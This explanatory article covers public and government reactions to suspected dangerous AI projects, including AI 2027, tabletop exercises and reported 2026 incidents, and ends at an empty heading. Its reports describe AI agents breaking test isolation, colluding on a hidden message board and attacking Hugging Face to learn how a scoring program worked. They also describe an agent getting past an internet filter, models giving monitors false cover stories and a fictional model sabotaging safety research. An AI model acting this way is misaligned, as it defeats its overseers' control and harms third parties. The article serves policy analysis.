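# How the public and governments respond to a suspected dangerous AI project: coalitions, sabotage threats and international bans

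## What a suspected dangerous AI project is, and who could suspect it

A suspected dangerous AI project is an effort to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system that outsiders believe, with or without proof, could escape control or give its owner overwhelming power. The owner may be a company, a government or both together. The definition turns on belief, so it covers a harmless project that enough people fear and leaves out a dangerous one that nobody has noticed. Most of the worry attaches to frontier models, the AI models among the most capable in existence at a given time, and to what may follow them: artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general, which is a different and much weaker sense.)

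People react to a suspected dangerous AI project because they fear that its owner will lose control of the system, or that the owner will keep control and dominate everyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how each could happen. Most of its writers work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. A company could lose control if it sets its newest system to work on AI research without realising that the system covertly pursues goals its makers never intended, because the research job would give the system the access and computing power it needs. A company could come to dominate others if AI speeds up AI research so much that the company accumulates power nobody outside has detected or checked.

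Evidence that an AI system obeys its owner reassures people who fear losing control of it, but alarms those who fear how the owner will use it. A rival state that expects to be dominated has a reason to build its own system faster or to damage the owner's. A state that expects loss of control gains nothing from building a second uncontrollable system, and it can at least hope to persuade the owner to stop, because the owner would also be a victim.

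### Why outsiders can only suspect

The strongest AI systems are first used inside the companies that build them. Stix and colleagues use the term "internal deployment" for making a system available only within the developer's own organisation. An unreleased model, one that its developer uses or tests but has not offered to the public, may already be writing code and helping to design its successor. It often runs with fewer restrictions than a public model would. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point to "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and to permissions that no customer gets, such as launching training runs.

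Outsiders can learn about an AI product on the market from user complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. When a company uses a system only internally, they have none of this evidence and learn only what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors from the US regulator work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit their trial protocols before testing starts.

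In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, held models far more powerful than any they had released. People inside both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them publicly. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Withholding models would also make suspicion harder to settle, because outsiders would lose the evidence that public use provides.

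Frontier training leaves some traces that are hard to hide, because it takes many thousands of specialised chips and the electricity to run them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, at about 130 megawatts (MW). At that rate, a 10 MW site holds roughly 7,700 H100s. Analysts express stocks of other chips as "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same computing power.

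Power use can yield a list of suspect sites, but it cannot show what the chips are computing, and many innocent sites draw steady loads too. These include smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals, as well as ordinary data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Above 0.1 MW, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000. A determined state could also generate its own power, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters. It lists suppliers' records, satellite images and open sources such as news reports and social media posts as possible clues to a hidden site, and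 expects the images and open sources to help most when inspectors can follow them up on the ground.

Other evidence is less conclusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence services could look for chip rentals and unusual hiring in financial data, and anyone can read what a project's scientists publish. Amateurs also look for signs of unannounced models. The Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức reported in *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới* that in early November 2026 users spotted an unannounced "gpt-6.2-astra" on the usage page of OpenAI's programming tool, where one account's figures showed it handling 19.8% of requests. Someone else found a hidden "Mythos 5.5" label in the code of an Anthropic web page, and it was gone by the next day. Neither company had confirmed either model. Files that circulated as a snapshot of the next Mythos in training turned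 out to be fake, most likely random numbers.

The rest becomes public through leaks, disclosures and incidents. A leak is information that becomes public without the owner's consent. A disclosure is information that the owner or a government publishes. Anthropic, for example, reported that its staff became on average four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that no standard procedure exists for such disclosures, so companies choose what to reveal. Some incidents are too large to keep secret, such as the 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, in which unreleased models caused the damage.

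### Who can know what

Staff know the most about a project and know it first, even when the project is secret government work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that even a carefully compartmentalised state project involves many people, any of whom may talk. But if Mills's sources are right that internal models hid their reasoning or produced a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them, insiders are also working from suspicion. Mills had two dozen sources, which is a lot for one news story but does not show how common the worry is among employees as a whole.

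The home government relies on what the law requires companies to report. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use and incident reports within 15 days, and it protects some whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours but gives whistleblowers no protection, according to Kwon and Casper's reading of it in January 2026. Under both laws, the state receives summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them. The federal government is also short of expertise. In November 2026, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described a federal testing centre with no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and two unnamed former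 officials said the government had asked its staff to report informally to the White House.

Rival intelligence services have spies, intercepted communications and satellites, and they track where chips go. In October 2026 Swan, Haberman and colleagues reported in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot* that US agencies had put an executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, under surveillance over possible diversion of chips to China, and had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. The report relies on unnamed people briefed on classified material. Nvidia replied that customers such as Megaspeed receive nothing relevant to national security. The episode illustrates that foreign services most easily collect information about hardware and contacts, which is not enough to establish whether a particular model is dangerous.

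Independent evaluators can examine a project much more closely if the company lets them in. They usually tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, company laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk staff. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News) reports that METR may publish without the company's approval, and that Anthropic may ask for cuts only in narrow categories such as customer data. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,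 but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Evaluators get such access only if the company agrees, and a project with something to hide is unlikely to agree.

Journalists depend on everyone listed above for information, and on staff most of all. They can turn one employee's worry into a national issue within a day, but they usually can't show the public the evidence.

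### From public pressure to an enforced ban

Outsiders who suspect a project have six broad responses. In rising order of severity:

1. Public pressure: protest, press campaigns, resignations, the loss of customers or investors.
2. Domestic law: the home state demands reports, imposes conditions or orders a halt.
3. Joint demands by states: several governments together call on the owner to explain itself, admit inspectors or stop.
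4. Sanctions: states cut the project off from money, trade or chips.
5. Sabotage: deliberate damage to the project, by cyberattack, covert action or military strike, short of general war.
6. An enforced ban: states outlaw the activity for everyone, themselves included, and back the rule with inspections and penalties.

The list ranks a ban above an air strike because a ban stops a whole line of work everywhere, while a strike hits particular sites, which the owner may rebuild. Governments that mean to enforce a ban against an unwilling state may also end up using sabotage. A moratorium, a temporary halt to an activity, can appear at several points on the list, since scientists may adopt one voluntarily and legislatures may require one.

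A pre-emptive military attack responds to an imminent threat, while a preventive one aims to stop a capability that may become a threat later. Almost any attack on an AI project would be preventive, because a training run gives no sign of imminent danger comparable to troops massing on a border, so the attacker has to act on a forecast. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, covered a proposal for possible preventive strikes on Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of tasks.

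A ban needs verification, which means methods for the parties to check that the others comply. The best-known model is nuclear safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for and inspects nuclear material. Every such system faces two problems. The first is dual use, which means that the same equipment or research can serve both permitted and prohibited ends. A hall full of AI chips looks much the same whether it runs a chatbot or trains a forbidden model. The second is breakout, a rapid move from permitted activity to a prohibited capability before others can react. A country with a large legal stock of chips could attempt this without building anything new.

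Limits on AI also need a unit. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total FLOP measures the size of a training run. It equals the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed achieved in practice, times the duration in seconds. An H100 manages about 10^15 operations per second at most in a number format common in training. Assume 100,000 of them running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

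100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

A tenth of the chips would do the same total computation in 1,000 days while drawing about 13 MW instead of 130. A project can therefore make itself harder to detect by training more slowly, and an inspector who knows only a site's power draw cannot tell how large a model has been trained there.

### MIRI's four scenarios

Which responses are realistic depends on the arrangements states have already made about AI in general. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, describes four such arrangements. The team regards loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default outcome of building artificial superintelligence (ASI) in the near term, and this view influences how it assesses each arrangement.

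Under light-touch regulation, governments mostly leave companies alone. The team expects companies to race one another and foreign states to steal their models. It doubts that any government will stay uninvolved once private AI affects national security. In November 2026 the Associated Press still described an American industry "largely entrusted to police itself", so this remained the scenario closest to reality.

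In a US national project, the government restricts exports, helps companies with security and leads a race to ASI. If the ASI worked and obeyed, the United States could gain a decisive advantage over every other state and shut down competing projects.

The threat of sabotage is an arrangement in which great powers keep AI below a danger threshold by threatening to disable each other's projects. It is close to the deterrence doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The limits of outside observation matter most here, because each side must detect a dangerous project and disable it before its owner can turn it into a decisive advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also notes that security at the main projects must be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the projects.

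In a coordinated halt, states first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. They then use it for a moratorium that could last decades. This is the only one of the four that the team endorses, and its risk ratings show why:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
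| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

("Bad lock-in" means a harmful order that becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.)

The team derived these ratings mainly from its own descriptions of the scenarios, which favours the halt. The halt's low rating for war makes sense if the great powers have agreed to stop, but less sense if it has to be enforced on a nuclear-armed state that refused. The team lists "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks. The scenarios also overlap. Rivals who want reliable sabotage need so much insight into each other's projects that they may move towards joint monitoring, which is much of what the off switch requires.

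### Five questions for every case

People suspected secret, dangerous projects before AI existed, and the same questions apply to a nuclear programme, a biological weapons laboratory and an AI company.

- How did the project come to light? A defector, a satellite image and an official announcement differ in credibility and in how much warning they give.
- Was the suspicion right? The project may not have existed, may have been further behind than people feared, or may have been worse.
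- Who joined whom? Allies of the owner sometimes side with its rivals, and sometimes its own public does.
- What did they do, and how far up the order of severity did they go?
- Did it work? A response can end a project, delay it, drive it into hiding or speed it up, and the people who chose it may not learn which for years.

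## AI 2027: a forecast of what a leak would set off

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake human abilities by the end of 2027. Five writers published it in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, turned the group's material into a narrative. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is racing a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. Much of it concerns the technology, but one part covers what outsiders do when they learn of a dangerous system that its owner has kept secret.

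The group wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over repeatedly until the result seemed plausible. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people. They present the story as a prediction, not advice. They warn that the forecast for 2025 and 2026 is much better grounded than what follows, because for those years they could extend measured trends in computing power and test scores. The leak and the reaction to it fall in 2027, in the less grounded part.

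In July 2025 the authors added a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI could do any coding task as well as a top company's best engineer. In November 2025 they said that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and their medians had been somewhat later.

### Rivals know before allies do

In January 2027 OpenBrain decides to keep a model called Agent-2 to itself. The people who know what it can do are the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and the Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years. In February China steals the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. AI 2027 describes about 25 servers each leaking 4% of the file, in a theft that takes less than two hours.

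The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has by then moved 40% of its AI computing power to a single hardened site cut off from outside networks. This attempt at sabotage fails eight months before the American public learns of any reason to worry. Both countries also reposition forces around Taiwan.

In May the US government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or their access because they might talk to the press. America's allies know very little. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI testing institute before deploying them, but the agreement covers only deployment to outside customers, so the company can use a model internally for months without telling the institute. This step is among the best-founded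 in the story because it relies only on a gap between internal and external deployment that real AI laws and agreements have struggled to close.

In July, competing American companies lobby for rules that would slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because the President already supports OpenBrain. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini. A week earlier, outside evaluators had trained a copy on public biological data and found that it could guide amateurs in making a bioweapon. By now 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure, a net approval of −35%. *AI 2027* attributes the disapproval to people seeing AI as a plot by big technology companies to take their jobs.

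By August the company's net rating is falling towards −40%, and the White House has concluded that AI systems now dominate AI research. It offers the public job training and unemployment insurance. It gives its closest intelligence allies limited access to a newer model, to build goodwill in case of a conflict with China. It also asks the Pentagon to plan a preventive attack on Chinese data centres, as a last resort if America's lead is threatened.

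In AI 2027, China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, against 70% for American companies, and its models are two months behind. It therefore wants arms control, but its approaches to US diplomats lead nowhere. American officials discuss a treaty and how to monitor it, but they would rather extend their lead. AI 2027 follows ordinary bargaining logic here, in which only the side that is behind wants a freeze. The pattern repeats in November, in the darker of the story's two endings. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", even though China's leader is offering unprecedented concessions and most Americans favour talks.

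### The leak of October 2027

In September OpenBrain's safety researchers start to suspect its newest model, Agent-4, of working against them. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some safety research, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do that research badly. Tools that read its internal activity also pick up thoughts of deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. The researchers write a memo, and the safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 until they understand what is happening. The leaders hesitate, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind.

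In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, which runs the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The article also cites tests of the model's skill at designing bioweapons, persuading people and doing office work. The public, already hostile to AI, becomes angrier, partly because of Chinese and Russian propaganda bots. One in five Americans now names AI as the country's most important problem. In the more hopeful ending, this puts AI at the top of Gallup's list for the first time.

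AI 2027 gives no approval rating for OpenBrain in the weeks after the leak. The next rating, in the hopeful ending, is a net approval of about −20% in March 2028. That is better than before the leak, even though most people by then want AI development to stop. AI 2027 doesn't explain the improvement, but OpenBrain may be getting some credit for having slowed down.

Congress subpoenas administration officials, company executives and safety team members. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority, though they disagree about whether the reason is lost jobs, an uncontrollable system or dangerous capabilities. Allied governments are furious to discover that Washington has been placating them with obsolete models. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join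 them.

The White House also fears Agent-4 and the power OpenBrain has gathered. It sets up an Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders, then tells the public that the company was out of control but no longer is. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest. The worried researchers ask the committee to end all use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would lose the lead to the Chinese project unless the government sabotaged it, probably with military strikes, or obtained a last-minute treaty.

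AI 2027 has two endings, depending on which side wins the committee's 6–4 vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to carry on. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 AI systems kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to slow down, and public anger leads OpenBrain to bring in several dozen outside safety researchers, five times the expertise it had. To find out whether the suspicion is right, they question isolated copies of Agent-4 until the copies contradict one another, which finally convinces the company's leaders to shut the model down.

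Even then, no ban follows. In the slowdown ending, the American and Chinese governments spend December 2027 considering a pause, a joint project, an inspection body modelled on the IAEA, and war. They do nothing, because neither wants to be seen giving in or believes that verification would catch cheating. By February 2028, American cyberattacks are slowing the Chinese project by 40%, and China is making vague threats of war.

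### The weakest steps

The foreign coalition is the hardest part to believe. European governments have good reason to be angry about being fooled, and China has wanted a slowdown since August. But "AI 2027" gives no particular reason for India or Israel to join a campaign against Washington within weeks, and Israel would be risking a great deal. The coalition also only demands a pause. None of its members threatens sanctions or tries to hold up the supply of chips, although a Taiwanese company makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. Four months later, in the slowdown ending, some European leaders want their own AI programme. Governments may do that when their demands go unanswered, but it suggests that the unity at the summits was never going to last.

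The vote is a storytelling device. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the branching point and wrote the most likely path they could find in which humans stay in control. The committee votes 6–4 in both endings but in opposite directions, so the outcome depends on two people changing sides. In the slowdown ending, the committee acts because of "immense public pressure" and its own fear of the model, but the same leak and backlash precede the opposite decision in the race ending. The story therefore can't be used to judge how much public pressure would be enough.

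Nearly every refusal to stop also depends on DeepCent being two months behind. If the gap were two years, the case for continuing with a suspect model would be much weaker. The speed of AI research matters just as much. By September, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a subpoena or a summit is out of date before anyone can act on it. AI 2027 estimates that going from AI that does most of a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses people at everything could take up to five times as long as in its scenario, or as little as a fifth as long. On the slower path, Congress would have years to pass a law.

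The leak itself is easier to believe. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety staff have a frightening memo that management won't act on, and in 2026 real employees took their fears about unreleased models to the press.

### What happened when people played it out

*AI 2027* does not report how often players in its 25 or so tabletop exercises chose a pause, a strike or a treaty. RAND, a nonprofit policy research organisation in California, has published more detail about its own exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario over two months from the spring of 2025, with 14, 13, 12 and 11 players. Of those 50 people, 17 were current or former US government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts. They played the President's most senior national security advisers, and each run lasted two hours.

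The game opens with a huge cyberattack that takes over vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players don't know who did it. A week later in game time, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible and have spread around the world.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move first around Taiwan. If an AI had escaped control, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop it spreading. They saw that they could hardly do both, since China would be unlikely to open its networks after watching American forces mobilise off its coast. All four groups said that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and wanted a private channel to Beijing set up in advance. In every run, at least some players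 also wanted plans for quickly developing AI for cyberdefence.

This differs from the story, in which Washington rejects Beijing's approaches. The players knew from the game's briefing that the AI was the attacker, whereas in October 2027 the fictional Oversight Committee has only a memo full of red flags, and the Chinese threat looks solid. The two results are consistent if governments cooperate against an AI that has plainly escaped but compete while they only suspect one. If so, a leak alone would be less likely to bring about a ban.

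Only two of the four groups chose to discuss the public. They worried about panic and agreed that the government would need a message for the public, but could not agree on what the government should ask people to do. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

Canada's government has considered similar questions from the position of an ally. On 26 March 2025 its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, brought about 30 people to Ottawa for a day, among them intelligence officials and AI researchers. The report appeared in 2026. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, combine five rates of AI progress, two degrees of human control and three levels of competition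 into 30 possible worlds for 2030. They develop five of them:

- AI progress stalls while its use spreads.
- AI stops just short of human level, with a sudden leap still possible.
- Several owners hold controllable ASI.
- One owner holds the only controllable ASI.
- ASI escapes control.

For the last case, the report proposes internationally coordinated emergency plans, which could include destroying the data centre where the system runs or shutting down the internet. These are a last resort, since such a system might talk people out of acting until it was too late. The report's preferred approach is to prevent anyone from building AGI or ASI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. If the leading AI powers won't cooperate, other governments should lay the groundwork for agreements that those powers could join later. Middle powers could therefore act before a leak, whereas the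 European leaders in *AI 2027* start only after one. One suggestion from the workshop was to agree on protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", an idea close to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

None of this work gives probabilities. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose their scenarios because they were challenging and neglected. They think controllable ASI is highly unlikely on short timelines, but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. Smith and colleagues use games to find out what officials would need to know and which plans they lack. Four runs can be enough for that, and it is useful to learn that every group wanted a channel to Beijing. But the runs can't show how often a real cabinet would choose cooperation, particularly because the organisers wrote the crisis, changed it slightly between runs and had imaginary staff supply the options.

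The studies are not fully independent either. The Ottawa report cites *AI 2027* as an example of a scenario study, and RAND found many of its players through their work on AI policy or other invitees' recommendations. Experts imagined the public in all of the studies, so the figures of −35% and one American in five are guesses that only polls and real events can test.

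## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: incidents, leaks and the American reaction

During 2026, Americans heard about several AI systems that had broken into computers they were not supposed to reach, or that had frightened the people building them. The companies disclosed some of this themselves, and insiders told reporters about other parts. One model became known because its developer had left the files publicly accessible. These cases make it possible to compare how people react to a leak, as *AI 2027* imagined, with how they react to an attack that has already happened.

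### An accidental leak in March

Late in March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had an unannounced model called Claude Mythos. *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (The Decoder, 2026) traced the leak to the software behind Anthropic's website, which made uploaded files public by default. This exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including two drafts of a blog post announcing the model, one using the name Mythos and the other Capybara. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and called it "a step change". The general public therefore first heard of Mythos by accident, although a few customers were already testing it.

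The drafts described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted that later ones would exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could cope with. But Anthropic had written this for publication, along with a plan for a slow release that would start with customers testing the model's uses in cybersecurity. The leak meant the company could not choose the date, but did it little other harm. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post about Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei later wrote that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

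### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had been testing how well its agents could hack, and did not work out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that they were probably responsible.

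OpenAI published that report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, published their own investigations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* repeats OpenAI's simpler account that two models escaped a test environment to cheat on an evaluation. The figures of two models and 1,200 agents are compatible because many agents can run on one model.

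This is evidence that isolation failed and that hundreds of agents could cooperate on a real crime while their owner believed it was running a test. It is not evidence that an AI was determined to take over.

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. House Democrats, citing the *New York Times*, repeated this account in a letter that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. On 29 October, the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay was an easy test, since the company already knew what it was looking for, but it suggests that the two employees were right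 to ask for better monitoring. Their warning would have been more useful to outsiders than anything that leaked during the year, but the public learned of it only after the damage was done.

Anthropic also searched about 481 million of its own transcripts and found four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the names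 of the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a sensible precaution, but it means readers have only the company's word that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

### Inquiries, pauses and a shelved model

In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the FTC had started its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

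OpenAI acted before the politicians did. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding success. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

A second, wider pause followed in September. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter meant to block its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), linked the pause to the chatbot episode. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites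 over the summer. Both explanations could be true, and in both OpenAI was responding to its models' behavior.

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' summary in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI had not necessarily given up on the series. In early November users found traces of an unannounced "gpt-6.2-astra", which, if genuine, suggest that a successor was already in use.

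### A bill to ban superintelligence and an accord with no legal force

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. The second criterion makes the bill broader than its title suggests, because it could cover a system that is superhuman only at designing viruses.

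The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would then have to send the department their plans before starting work on a model and get its approval before releasing the model to the public. A company that planned to use a model only internally would have to file a plan but might never need that approval, so the department's control over such models would depend largely on what it could do with the plans.

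A separate clause bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. This may be the bill's most far-reaching provision. If insiders are right that unreleased models already give their monitors false explanations, the clause would apply to existing systems.

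Casar said that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill partly addresses this objection by requiring the new department to pursue agreements with other countries to ban superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic group, praised the two lawmakers for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

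In the week the bill appeared, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race in AI "wins". On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *Robust Internal Control*, 2026), but it has no legal force.

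### Three researchers lose their jobs

In October the press reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. He was then at Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers said they had never given its confidential information to anyone outside. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's rules cover more than confidential information, and the deleted messages can't be checked.

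Twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, raised the case in their letter of 29 October to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep the pause on OpenAI's most capable models until there was independent oversight. Constantin counts 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. The signatories could not compel an answer because their party was still in the minority.

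The firings matter because outsiders depend heavily on staff to learn what happens inside these companies. State laws give AI whistleblowers patchy protection at best, and a private chat with a nonprofit researcher is very different from a formal report to the authorities. An employee who saw three colleagues dismissed would have good reason to say nothing or to talk to a reporter anonymously. Anonymity can protect the employee's job, but it also prevents anyone from questioning the source in public.

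### The midterms and the polls

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of 100 in the Senate. AI was part of the reason. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Voters also passed 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centres.

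It is hard to tell how much of this came from fear of an AI escaping control. The exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, and people dislike data centres for reasons unrelated to rogue agents, such as their electricity bills. The same doubt applies to a Gallup poll that Giella (2026) cites in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and nearly half were strongly opposed. A Politico poll in the same article is more direct evidence of such fear, as about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

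Two in three is a large share for a risk that most politicians had barely mentioned a few years earlier. But people who see a moderate risk may still want the technology, or prefer testing to a ban. Sanders has also cited polling in which 81% thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI, but that result doesn't show what they want Congress to do.

These polls also don't show that the summer's incidents changed anyone's mind. To show that, pollsters would have needed to ask comparable samples the same question before July and again afterwards. Nor can the polls be used to test the approval ratings imagined in *AI 2027*, because their questions were about data centres, Congress and human extinction, not about OpenAI or Anthropic.

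### The Axios report of 24 November

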